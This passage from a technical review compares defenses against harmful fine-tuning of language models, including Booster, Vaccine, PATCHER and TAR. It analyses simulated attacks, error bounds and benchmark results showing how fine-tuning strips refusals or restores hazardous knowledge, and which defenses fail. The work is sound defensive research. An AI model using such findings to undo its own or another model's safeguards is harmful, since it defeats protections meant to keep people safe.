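The distance D can be estimated for Booster's own tests. Huang and colleagues train for 2,000 steps (20 epochs of 1,000 examples in batches of ten), using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001. In the simulated attack, their released code divides the harmful gradient by its length across all trained weights, so the whole step has length 0.1.

The real attack's distance depends on how many weights LoRA trains. The adapters have rank 32. Suppose they cover two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, as when a developer follows the example in the documentation of Hugging Face, whose software is widely used for LoRA, and targets the query and value matrices. The number of trained weights is then

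2 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 16.8 million

If Adam moves each of the 16.8 million trainable weights by the full learning rate of 0.00001, one step has length 0.00001 × √16,800,000, or about 0.04. Booster's simulated step is about two and a half times as long. After 2,000 full-sized steps, the weights are about 82 from where they started if every step points the same way, and about 1.8 if the directions are random, since the distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps. The table also gives the result if LoRA covers all seven weight matrices in each layer.

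| Matrices covered per layer | Trained weights | One step | 2,000 steps in random directions | 2,000 steps in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 million | 0.04 | 1.8 | 82 |
| 7 | 80 million | 0.09 | 4.0 | 179 |

These distances are estimates that assume a constant learning rate, and a schedule that lowers it during training would reduce them. In addition, most of the movement serves the ordinary task, since only about one example in each batch of ten is harmful. Still, even the random walk over the smaller set of weights goes 18 times as far as the simulated step.

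A bigger problem is that moving the same distance in the adapter can change the model by different amounts. LoRA adds sBA to a weight matrix, where A and B are the two trained matrices and s is a scaling factor. Because A and B are multiplied together, the effect of a movement of 0.1 depends on their current values. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) explains that in ordinary LoRA, s is a setting called alpha (unrelated to Booster's α) divided by the rank. Huang and colleagues use an alpha of 4 and a rank of 32, so s is one eighth. Earlier work cited in *Stochastic Projections* suggests that A barely changes during fine-tuning while B changes significantly.

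Those values may differ between the simulated and the real attack. By default, B starts at zero in a new adapter, so the adapter has no effect on the model and the gradient for A is zero. The first real step therefore moves only B. The simulated step perturbs an adapter that safety training has already changed. In Vaccine, Huang and colleagues merge the safety adapter into the model before fine-tuning and give the customer's run a new one. If they did the same for Booster, the simulated and real attacks change different sets of parameters, and the ratio of 18 is only a rough indication of scale.

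The optimizer affects these distances even more. With plain gradient descent, the same learning rate and gradients of length 1, 2,000 steps could move the weights by at most 0.02, one fifth of Booster's simulated step. A proof about plain gradient descent at a typical Adam learning rate therefore covers much smaller weight changes than those produced by the attacks people run.

### A bound on the error from simulating too few steps

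*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* examines what a defender loses by simulating a shorter attack. It proposes PATCHER, a defense that trains a model to refuse after hundreds of simulated attack steps, and supports this defense with two propositions.

Let z_T(w) be the weights that an attacker reaches from w after T steps of plain gradient descent on the harmful loss. The attacker will take T_test steps, so the defender would like to lower the alignment loss at the end of the attack:

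F(w) = f(z_T_test(w))

Computing the gradient of F exactly would mean tracing how each change in w affects every later attack step. Instead, the defender simulates T_train steps, computes the alignment gradient at the point reached, and applies it to w. This stand-in gradient is

ĝ_def = ∇f(z_T_train(w))

Antibody's refusal term is a one-step version of the same idea. Booster instead penalizes the fall in harmful loss, so the proposition doesn't apply to it directly.

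The relative error of the stand-in is

σ = ‖ĝ_def − ∇F(w)‖ / ‖∇F(w)‖

If σ is below 1, a small enough step along the stand-in gradient still lowers F. Above 1, the step could make the model less safe after the attack. Proposition 1 gives the bound

σ ≤ η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)] + terms in η² and higher

for T_train no greater than T_test. The constants describe the losses near the attacker's path:

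- η is the attacker's learning rate, which the simulated attack shares.
- M₋ limits how fast the harmful gradient changes per unit of distance.
- M₊ does the same for the alignment gradient.
- G limits how long the harmful gradient can be relative to the alignment gradient between steps T_train and T_test.

The proof splits the error into two parts, one of which comes from ignoring how w affects the later attack steps. Each step multiplies a small change in the attacker's position by I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of h at that point. I − ηH differs from the identity by at most ηM₋, so the neglected effect adds up to about ηM₋T_test over the whole attack.

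The rest comes from stopping the simulation early. Each missing step would have moved the weights by η‖∇h‖, which is at most ηG‖∇f‖. That movement could have changed the alignment gradient by at most M₊ times the distance moved, which is at most a fraction ηM₊G of the gradient's length. Adding up these changes over the missing steps gives the term with T_test − T_train.

### How much the bound proves

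Simulating more steps lowers the upper bound on the error, which supports the idea behind PATCHER. But the actual error of a one-step simulation may still be small. If both losses were straight lines along the attack, for example, the error would be zero however few steps the defender simulated. Showing that one step must do badly would require a lower bound on the error.

The bound also doesn't match PATCHER's results very well. The paper's default attack takes 2,000 steps, so going from ordinary safety training (T_train = 0) to one simulated step reduces the bound's second term by 0.05%. Going from 50 to 300 steps reduces it by only 13%, yet the paper reports that protection improved a great deal over this range. Beyond 300 steps the gains diminished, although the bound keeps falling at the same rate. Something other than this bound must explain most of the pattern.

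A longer simulation does not change the first term, ηM₋T_test. Even when the simulated attack has exactly the right length, the defender ignores how w influences the attacker's path. In that case, with η = 0.00001 and T_test = 2,000, the full formula in the proof guarantees σ < 1 only if M₋ is below about 35.

The constructed example shows how much the first term can matter. A small shift in the starting point moves the attacker's position after 80 steps by about 34 times as much, because an attacker who starts a little closer to the steep part also reaches it sooner. The true gradient is therefore about 34 times as long as the stand-in, a relative error of about 0.97 even when the attack length is exactly right. The stand-in has the correct sign in this one-weight example, but in a model with millions of weights, stretching some directions more than others would also change the gradient's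 direction.

The assumption about G is harder to satisfy for a well-trained model. Safety training makes the alignment gradient small at the released weights, while the harmful gradient may be large, so G can be very large early in an attack. In a one-step simulation, the bound has to cover nearly all of those early points. In a longer simulation it doesn't, which may be a better argument for simulating many steps than the number of steps a one-step simulation leaves out.

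The proposition also assumes that the simulated and real attacks use the same data and plain gradient descent. PATCHER's experiments meet neither assumption. Both attacks use AdamW, and in the default test the attacker mixes 200 harmful examples with 800 math problems, while the defender simulates training on harmful examples only. The paper suggests that the data mismatch may explain why the gains level off, since two attacks on different data move farther apart the longer they run.

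### What a single step gets right

A single step can still be a reasonable choice if the defender's harmful examples resemble the attacker's. The simulated step then starts in the right direction and stays a fair guide until the gradient has changed by about as much as its own length. Normalizing the step also helps, because a raw gradient step would shrink as the defense succeeded. Booster keeps testing the same distance, which by the estimate above is longer than one real step.

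The defender also takes many such steps, starting from different weights. Huang and colleagues' safety training runs for 10,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.0005, 50 times the attacker's. On the same assumptions as before, a full-sized update moves the weights by about 2, or 20 times the length of the simulated step. Booster therefore penalizes steep harmful loss at many widely separated points, and the flat region around the released weights could be much wider than 0.1. We can't tell from the first-order argument whether it is.

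And a delay may be all the defender needs, if the attacker's budget is small or a provider limits the customer's training.

The most practical argument for a single step is that it takes little compute, but a long simulation can also take little compute per update if the defender reuses it. PATCHER simulates one long attack, records the total change in the weights, δ, and applies it in many defensive updates. In the paper's main setup, a 300-step attack serves 1,000 updates, each of which computes the alignment gradient at both w and w + δ. Including the attack, that averages 2.3 gradient evaluations per update, fewer than Booster's three.

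Reuse introduces an error of its own, because δ describes an attack on the old weights and the model keeps changing. Proposition 2 limits this error. It assumes that the simulated and real attacks have the same length T, and that the defender has taken k steps since computing δ. Then

σ ≤ B + η²M₋M₊Tk + terms in η³ and higher

where B is the error from ignoring the effect of w on the attacker's path, about ηM₋T. After k defensive steps, the weights have moved by an amount proportional to ηk. The attack vector changes by at most about ηM₋T times that movement, so the extra error contains η twice.

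Under the proposition, the extra error is negligible for a small enough learning rate η if k is fixed, but in practice k is large. The ratio of the extra term to ηM₋T is ηM₊k. With PATCHER's learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 updates per attack, this ratio is 0.01M₊, so reuse adds relatively little error only if M₊ is well below 100.

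## Experiments that change the size or length of the simulated attack

In theory, one small step can miss most of what a long attack does, but the theory doesn't show how often this happens in real models. The most direct test is to keep the defense the same and change only the simulated attack. Researchers have tried making the single step larger and adding more steps, with very different results.

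### One larger step

Huang and colleagues trained Booster with several values of the step length α. They then tested each model against their default attack, which takes 2,000 LoRA steps on sentiment data of which 10% is harmful.

| Length of the simulated step, α | Harmful score after the attack (%) | Accuracy on the sentiment task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 93.4 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 | 92.8 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
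| 0.5 | 72.4 | 92.7 |
| 1 | 78.0 | 89.1 |

With α at 0, Booster is plain safety training. A short step brought the harmful score down from 31.8 to below 10. The gap between the scores of 4.7 and 8.3 may be noise, since Huang and colleagues report 4.0 in another test for what looks like the default setting. The jump at 0.5 is much too large to be noise. A model trained against a step of length 0.5 ended up far more harmful than one trained without a simulated attack.

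Huang and colleagues suggest that a large step makes training unstable and no longer resembles a harmful update. The lower task accuracy at α = 1 is consistent with instability. The penalty may also have become too strong. To first order it equals λα‖g‖, so raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by five.

The tests of λ make this third explanation unlikely. With α at 0.1 and λ at 50, the product λα is 5 and the harmful score was 23.4. With α at 1 and λ at 5, the product is also 5, but the score was 78.0. Raising λ to give a product of 2 resulted in a score of 5.2, while raising α to give a product of 2.5 resulted in 72.4. A longer step therefore raises the harmful score apart from its effect on λα.

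Some of that damage may come from the second-derivative term that Booster leaves out, which matters more for longer steps. Relative to the rest of the penalty's gradient, the omitted term is about five times as large at a step size of 0.5 as at 0.1. Huang and colleagues didn't compute the exact gradient, so their results don't show whether the simulation or the update was at fault. They also measured these harmful scores only after the attack, so a score above 70 could mean either that the attack removed the model's refusals or that the model never learned to refuse properly.

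Whatever the cause, one bigger step did not replace many small ones. A step of length 1 gave the worst score, even though it is closer than a step of 0.1 to the distance the real attack moves the weights, which is an estimated 1.8 or more. A single step of any length can't follow a real attack's changes of direction.

A defender therefore can't prepare for a stronger attacker just by raising α. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists this sensitivity to α as a weakness of such defenses and notes the same problem with the size of Vaccine's perturbation.

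### An early multi-step simulation

Defenses that simulate several steps are older than Booster. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted to release models that others could not easily adapt to a harmful task. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), consists of two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps. The outer loop then adjusts the original weights to make that fine-tuning less successful, while preserving performance on a desired task:

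min over w of [ d(w) − (1/K)(h(z₁(w)) + … + h(z_K(w))) ]

Here d is the loss on the desired task, h is the loss on the harmful task, and z_k(w) are the weights after k inner steps. MLAC also trains the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to reduce h as much as possible.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The desired task was to identify a person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender after the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". The attacker could make 50 attempts with different settings, each up to 1,000 steps long. When MLAC simulated 16 steps, the attacker did barely better than when starting from a randomly initialized model. When the defender raised the harmful loss only at the current weights, without simulating any steps, the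 attacker did as well as against an undefended model.

Simulating 16 steps was therefore enough to defend against an attack about 60 times as long. However, the harmful task was a choice between two labels, and the defender knew exactly which task to block. Henderson and colleagues compared 0, 4 and 16 steps, but not one, so their results support simulating an attack more strongly than they support using many steps instead of one.

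### How TAR simulates an attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the nested loops to a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights. They designed their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), mainly to stop attackers from restoring knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous texts toward random vectors. It then takes 750 outer steps, each of which works as follows:

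1. Copy the current weights w and fine-tune the copy for 64 AdamW steps, using one of several datasets and learning rates.
2. At every fourth point along this attack, compute the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack is failing.
3. Average these gradients, add the gradient of a retain loss at w, and use the result to update w.

The retain loss is low if the model still predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to their earlier values.

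In the third step, TAR uses the same first-order shortcut as Booster and PATCHER. It applies the gradients from the attacked weights directly to w, without accounting for how a change in w would alter the attack.

TAR also saves computation by using several points from a single attack. The point reached after 12 steps is the end of a 12-step attack, so one 64-step run provides 16 simulated attacks of different lengths. Running them separately would take 544 steps. The 16 attacks aren't independent, because each longer attack includes all the steps of the shorter ones.

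Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 26 different attacks of 500 steps each on the model with the biosecurity safeguard. Afterwards, the model answered an average of 35.2% of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for random guessing. A model with only the initial safeguard reached 61.6%, so most of the protection came from the simulated attacks. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions from 67.3% to 54.7% before any attack.

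### A defense that blocks only the first steps

The choice of tamper-resistance loss was crucial. One option, which MLAC also uses, is to reward a high cross-entropy loss for the attacker, which is the usual prediction loss on the attacker's own data. Tamirisa and colleagues capped this reward because the loss can otherwise grow without limit and training can diverge.

Even with the cap, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high only for the first few steps of the simulated attack. The loss was low again later in the attack, so the defense had made the attack start from a worse position without making it much harder.

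Tamirisa and colleagues had more success with entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. Entropy is highest when the model gives all 128,256 entries in its vocabulary the same probability. When TAR rewarded high entropy at the attacked weights, the simulated attacker eventually failed at all 64 steps instead of just the early ones.

A defender who simulated a single step against the failed version would have seen a very high harmful loss and wrongly concluded that the defense was working. Booster doesn't reward a high harmful loss, so it won't necessarily fail in this way, but it also constrains only the first step.

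Simulating many steps didn't prevent the problem by itself, because the model could satisfy much of the objective early in the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to large language models with a capped cross-entropy loss, and this version was also weaker than TAR. Its average biosecurity accuracy was 50.6% after attacks, and it answered fewer unrelated questions correctly before attacks. Differences in tuning could explain part of this gap.

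### From 8 to 64 simulated steps

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps, then attacked each for 1,000 steps on hazardous biology texts held out of training. The attacker's loss stayed at a high plateau before dropping. With more simulated steps, the plateau was higher and lasted longer.

This comparison favors longer simulations, but the runs that use them also get more training. If TAR computes a gradient at every fourth point, an 8-step simulation contributes two gradients to each update and a 64-step simulation contributes sixteen. Total computation also grows about eightfold. The shortest simulation has eight steps, so the comparison can't show how much worse a single step would be.

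The model trained against simulated 64-step attacks withstood much longer ones. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never fell below 7, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 1,100 for the correct next word. Against a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks, the same attack recovered the unlearned knowledge in fewer than 20 steps.

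The evidence that the plateau lasts for 500 steps is stronger than the evidence that it lasts for 1,000. Because of a software bug, the original test attacks presented their data in orders that TAR had already used in training. After fixing the bug, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different data orders. The plateau held for the first 500 steps in every run, but the results varied after that.

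When TAR withstood an attack, the attacked model usually did poorly on unrelated questions too, so a high harmful loss also doesn't mean that the attacker was left with a capable model lacking only the hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because they hold the attacker responsible for preserving the model's other abilities. TAR may therefore work partly as CTRAP is supposed to, by making harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

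### The same length protects refusals less

TAR was much less effective when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect refusals. The simulated attacks again had 64 steps, but TAR took only 100 outer steps. Their tamper-resistance loss was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer (here, a refusal) more likely relative to a rejected one (here, a harmful answer).

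By the end of training, the model favored the refusal in nearly every such comparison throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on Toxic-DPO, a dataset of harmful conversations that they hadn't used in training. After these attacks, the model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the original model after the same attacks.

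These attacks ran for ten epochs on 541 examples, or roughly 170 to 340 steps depending on the batch size. They were only about three to five times as long as the simulated attack, while TAR's protection of biosecurity knowledge held for at least eight times the simulated length, so the different data is a more likely reason for the failure than the number of steps. The training measure may also have been too easy to satisfy, since a model can favor a refusal over one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer.

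### Reusing one long attack

TAR needs a new attack for every outer step, which limits how long the attacks can be. PATCHER avoids this by reusing the displacement δ from one 300-step attack, called the attack vector, in 1,000 defensive updates. The standard version in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* consists of 15 such rounds. After each simulated attack, the defender returns to the weights from before it and trains on safe answers with the loss

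½f(w) + ½f(w + δ)

The first term trains refusals in the released model and the second trains them in the attacked one.

The equal weighting is a compromise. Giving more weight to the attacked model reduced the attack success rate further, but with all the weight on it, training became unstable and the released model sometimes wrote incoherent text.

PATCHER's training record suggests that different attacks partly share a direction, without which an attack vector would be of little use. Each round uses newly drawn harmful examples, yet the alignment loss rose less during the simulated attacks of later rounds. The harmful loss also stayed higher during these attacks than for a model with plain safety training, although PATCHER's objective doesn't include the harmful loss.

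### How PATCHER depends on length

PATCHER protected the model poorly with 50 simulated steps, and most of the gains from longer simulation came between 50 and 300 steps. The extra computation is unlikely to explain the improvement. If the number of defensive updates stayed the same, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps increased the number of gradient computations from about 30,750 by 3,750, or 12%. In this respect, the result is cleaner evidence for longer simulations than TAR's comparison, where computation grew along with length.

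A longer attack also moves the weights farther, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of distance from the effect of taking more steps. A researcher could separate them by stretching a 50-step attack vector to the length of a 300-step one and training against that. Booster's failure with large steps suggests that stretching wouldn't be enough, but Booster's step follows a single gradient and serves a different objective. Fifty steps may match the attack's eventual direction much more closely than one step does.

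### A 2,000-step comparison

The same paper compares PATCHER with other defenses under its default attack of 2,000 steps, which trains all the weights with a learning rate of 0.00001. The main model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights. The table gives attack success rates on requests from three test sets, averaged over five runs, along with the time and memory each defense needed.

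| Defense | Simulated attack | Defensive updates | AdvBench (%) | BeaverTails (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | None | 15,000 | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 | 1.00 | 35.0 |
| Vaccine | One step, on activations | 15,000 | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 | 1.33 | 35.5 |
| Booster | One step | 15,000 | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 3.32 | 54.3 |
| TAR | 64 steps | 250 | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 | 2.50 | 70.6 |
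| PATCHER | 300 steps, reused | 15,000 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 2.25 | 44.1 |

Neither one-step defense beat plain safety training on any of the three test sets. Booster did about as well as plain safety training on AdvBench and somewhat worse on the other two, and Vaccine did clearly worse on all three.

This happened even though the researchers tried 16 settings for Booster, from which they chose a step length of 0.02. If AdamW moves all 1.5 billion weights by the full learning rate, a single step of the real attack has length 0.4, which is 20 times as long as Booster's. PATCHER's 300 steps would cover a distance of about 7 even if their directions were random. Booster therefore simulated only a fraction of one real step in this test, whereas in Huang and colleagues' LoRA tests its step was probably longer than a real one.

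PATCHER's advantage shrank when the attacker used other harmful data. After an attack with examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, another collection of harmful answers, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 37.1% for PATCHER and 70.4% for plain safety training. After an attack with Toxic-DPO, it was 71.4% for PATCHER and 76.1% for plain safety training. Three hundred simulated steps on the defender's data thus gave little protection on AdvBench when the attacker's data was different enough.

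PATCHER also did better than the other defenses on larger models, but it did not always keep the success rate of harmful requests low. On Qwen3-4B, 33.1% of AdvBench requests succeeded after the attack with PATCHER, compared with 56.2% with plain safety training. On Llama3-8B, the rates were 56.4% and 90.7%.

### How much the judge matters

These success rates depend on Qwen3-Max, the model that graded the answers. The researchers also had four other models grade the results of the main attack. The next table shows the success rates averaged over the three test sets.

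| Judge | Plain safety training (%) | Booster (%) | PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 24.5 | 10.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

PATCHER has the lowest rate under all four judges, but its lead over plain safety training is 30 percentage points with Qwen3-Max as the judge and only 3 to 6 points with the other three. Under the same judges, Booster made the model 11 to 17 points more harmful than plain safety training did.

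A student also labeled 650 answers by hand and found 137 harmful. Qwen3-Max flagged 139, though not all the same ones, which suggests that its overall strictness is about right. However, the 21% it flagged is close to the attack success rate for PATCHER and far below the 51% for plain safety training. If most of the labeled answers came from PATCHER, the check provides little evidence about the answers on which the judges disagree most.

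The comparison is therefore good evidence that PATCHER beats one-step Booster against this attack, but much weaker evidence of how far PATCHER improves on using no simulated attack.

### Why TAR did worse with 64 steps than Booster with one

TAR's result suggests that a longer simulation doesn't always protect better. TAR simulated 64 steps, but the attack success rate against it on AdvBench was still 91.2%, compared with 57.4% for Booster.

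One likely reason is that TAR was trained for few steps. To keep its training budget similar to the others', the researchers gave it 250 outer steps, while Booster and PATCHER each took 15,000 updates. Tamirisa and colleagues had used only 100 outer steps for refusals, but they had started from a model that already refused harmful requests. The models in the PATCHER comparison could follow instructions but hadn't yet had safety training.

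The TAR model seems to have refused poorly even before the attack. In a separate test without fine-tuning, the researchers put five examples of compliance with harmful requests into the prompt. The TAR model gave harmful answers to 40.5% of AdvBench requests, compared with 12.0% for plain safety training and 9.0% for Booster. Much of the 91.2% may therefore reflect TAR's failure to teach refusal properly rather than the effect of the attack.

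Results for Llama3-8B support this explanation. The researchers ran out of memory when they tried to train TAR on that model, so they tested the version that TAR's developers had released. After harmful fine-tuning, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 80.8%, lower than Booster's 88.4%. It also did better than Booster on HEx-PHI but worse on BeaverTails.

Comparing attacks by step count can also be misleading when their learning rates differ. TAR's fastest simulated attacker uses a learning rate of 0.00004, four times PATCHER's, so in 64 steps it can move each weight about as far as PATCHER's simulated attacker does in 256. TAR's other two attackers are slower, but how far the weights move is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two defenses.

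A long simulated attack thus helps only if the model gets enough outer steps to learn from it and the loss measured after the attack corresponds to refusing. TAR suppressed knowledge well with 64 simulated steps, 750 outer steps and a loss suited to that purpose. For refusals, 64 simulated steps gave poor results with a different loss and fewer outer steps.

### Time and memory

Booster was the slowest defense in the comparison, even though its single-step simulation is meant to save computation. It took 3.32 hours, compared with 2.25 for PATCHER, because it computes two extra gradients in each of its 15,000 updates. PATCHER simulates 15 attacks of 300 steps each, for a total of 4,500 steps. Simulating a new 300-step attack for every update would have taken 4.5 million steps.

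TAR finished in 2.50 hours only because it made so few updates. Each update took about 36 seconds, so 15,000 would take 150 hours. TAR also needed twice as much memory as plain safety training. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight data-center graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each for their own work on Llama-3-8B.

PATCHER has to store the attack vector, which accounts for most of its extra 9 GB of memory. It can also run the simulated attack and the defensive updates in parallel on separate processors, with the attack using a slightly outdated copy of the weights. This reduced the time to 1.55 hours but raised total memory to 91 GB. Protection was about the same on AdvBench, where the attack success rate was 19.0%, but worse on BeaverTails, where it rose from 18.1% to 26.1%.

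Replacing the attack vector more often improves protection but usually takes more computation. The success rate of AdvBench requests against PATCHER fell from 18.2% with a new vector every 1,000 updates to 11.0% with one every 500 and 8.8% with one every 200. If every attack has 300 steps, these settings take an average of 2.3, 2.6 and 3.5 gradient computations per update. Booster, which simulates a one-step attack at every update, takes three. PATCHER with a new vector every 500 updates therefore takes less computation than Booster, and its success rate of 11.0% compares with 57.4% for Booster.

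## How one-step defenses perform in their authors' tests

Neither Booster nor Vaccine beat plain safety training in the PATCHER comparison, where the attacker trained all the weights for 2,000 steps. Both defenses did better in their original papers, but there the attacker trained only LoRA matrices, on mostly harmless data. Booster's original test used the same number of steps and the same learning rate (0.00001) as the PATCHER comparison.

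### Booster after 2,000 steps

In the default test of Huang and colleagues, where 10% of the SST2 data is harmful, Llama2-7B had a harmful score of 33.7% with plain safety training, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. Accuracy on the customer's task was about 93% in all three cases.

A model trained only against single steps of length 0.1 therefore held up fairly well over 2,000 real ones. Booster also worked on other models. On Gemma2-9B, the harmful score was 64.3% with plain safety training and 11.2% with Booster, and on Qwen2-7B it was 25.5% and 1.6%. Huang and colleagues also measured the Gemma2-9B score before fine-tuning, and it was at most 1.5% for every method, so the 53-point gap must have developed during the attack rather than come from differences in how well the models had initially learned to refuse.

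This is the best evidence that a one-step perturbation can stand in for a long attack. Huang and colleagues also tracked the harmful score during fine-tuning. The score hardly rose with Booster, but with plain safety training it was still rising at step 2,000, so it is unclear what a longer attack would do.

### Up to 5,000 steps

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the customer's dataset, which incidentally changed the attack's length. They trained for 20 epochs in batches of ten, so the number of steps was twice the number of examples, and their results cover attacks of 1,000 to 5,000 steps.

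| Steps | Harmful examples | Plain safety training (%) | Vaccine (%) | Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster has the lowest score in every row, but its score also rises faster with each increase in length. Its score after 4,000 steps matches that of plain safety training after 2,000. Booster roughly doubled the amount of fine-tuning needed to do the same damage, which is useful if the attacker's budget is limited. Vaccine delayed the damage much less. Its score after 5,000 steps matches that of plain safety training after 4,000.

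The delay was shorter when the customer's task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Booster's score rose from 3.6% after 1,000 steps to 38.5% after 4,000, while plain safety training reached 41.6% after 3,000. Vaccine did about as well as Booster on this task, with 36.9% after 4,000 steps.

### More steps or more harmful examples

Each row of the table adds both harmful examples and steps, so the table can't show which of the two causes the damage. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the dataset at 1,000 examples, and therefore the attack at 2,000 steps, and varied the harmful share from 0 to 20%. Some of these runs contain exactly as many harmful examples as a longer or shorter run in the first experiment, and the next table pairs them.

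| Harmful examples | Steps | SST2: plain (%) | SST2: Booster (%) | GSM8K: plain (%) | GSM8K: Booster (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 | 14.8 | 7.7 |
| 150 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 | 32.4 | 11.4 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 | 41.6 | 18.1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 | 58.6 | 38.5 |

The longer run has the higher score in all twelve comparisons, even though its extra examples are all harmless and both runs use each harmful example 20 times. Some of the gaps are within the noise, but it is unlikely that all twelve would favor the longer run by chance. A plausible explanation is that Adam rescales its updates, so spreading the same harmful examples over twice as many steps can let the weights move farther in the harmful direction.

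The number of harmful examples matters too, and on SST2 it matters more than the number of steps. Going from 100 to 200 harmful examples at 2,000 steps raised Booster's score from 8.3% to 25.5%, and doubling the steps with 200 examples raised it by another 8 points. On GSM8K, doubling the steps had the larger effect, adding 21 points, while the same increase in harmful examples added 8.

The longest attack in *Booster* used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Huang and colleagues trained on only 700 examples, 70 of them harmful, for 100 epochs, or 7,000 steps. Booster's score was 36.7%, against 40.7% for plain safety training and 43.4% for Vaccine. Its advantage had almost disappeared, even though the attack used fewer harmful examples than the default test. The change of task may be partly responsible, but so may the attack's length or its 100 repetitions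 of each harmful example.

Booster also needs a lot of safety training. With 500 refusal examples instead of 5,000, its score on SST2 was 26.6% after 2,000 steps and 71.8% after 5,000. Adding Vaccine lowered these scores only slightly, to 23.8% and 68.7%.

### Vaccine's own tests

Vaccine did worse in Huang and colleagues' first published tests of it. Those tests used smaller batches, so fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took 4,000 steps. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 55.2% for plain safety training and 48.2% for Vaccine.

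Most of that seven-point gap doesn't come from the harmful data, because the scores were already 48.6% and 42.4% when the customer's dataset contained no harmful examples. The Vaccine model gave harmful answers to 43.8% of requests before any fine-tuning, so the safety training hadn't worked very well and the attack had limited room to make things worse.

A fairer measure is how much the harmful examples added to each model's score:

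| Harmful share | Added to plain safety training (points) | Added to Vaccine (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 11.4 | 14.2 |

Vaccine blocked nearly all of the damage at 5% and very little at 10%. At 20% it did slightly worse than plain safety training by this measure. With 500 test requests, each score has a standard error of about two points, so only the general trend is reliable.

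Longer attacks weakened the safety of both models at a similar rate. With the harmful share fixed at 5%, increasing the attack from 2,000 to 10,000 steps raised the score from 49.6% to 61.4% for plain safety training and from 41.4% to 55.4% for Vaccine. On GSM8K, Huang and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on 4,000 or 5,000 examples (the paper gives both numbers), which is at least 40,000 steps. Vaccine ended at 65.0% and plain safety training at 68.4%.

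One result does support Vaccine's approximation, because it shows that the direction found by the single gradient computation matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based perturbation with random noise, the harmful score fell substantially only if the noise was strong enough to ruin performance on the customer's task. Moderate noise gave a harmful score of 56.0% and a task accuracy of 73.8%, while a gradient-based perturbation gave 49.0% and 93.6%.

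The protection also depended on which LoRA matrices the attack trained. When the customer's run continued training the safety adapter instead of a new one, Vaccine's lead on SST2 fell from 6.8 points to 3.0.

### Targeted Vaccine

Liu and colleagues tested Targeted Vaccine on models that had learned to refuse properly. All their safety-trained models scored below 2% after fine-tuning without harmful data, so the scores reported below are mostly due to the attack. The attack used 2,000 LoRA steps on SST2 data with a learning rate of 0.00001.

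| Harmful share | Plain safety training (%) | Vaccine (%) | TAR (%) | Targeted Vaccine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 35.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 48.3 |

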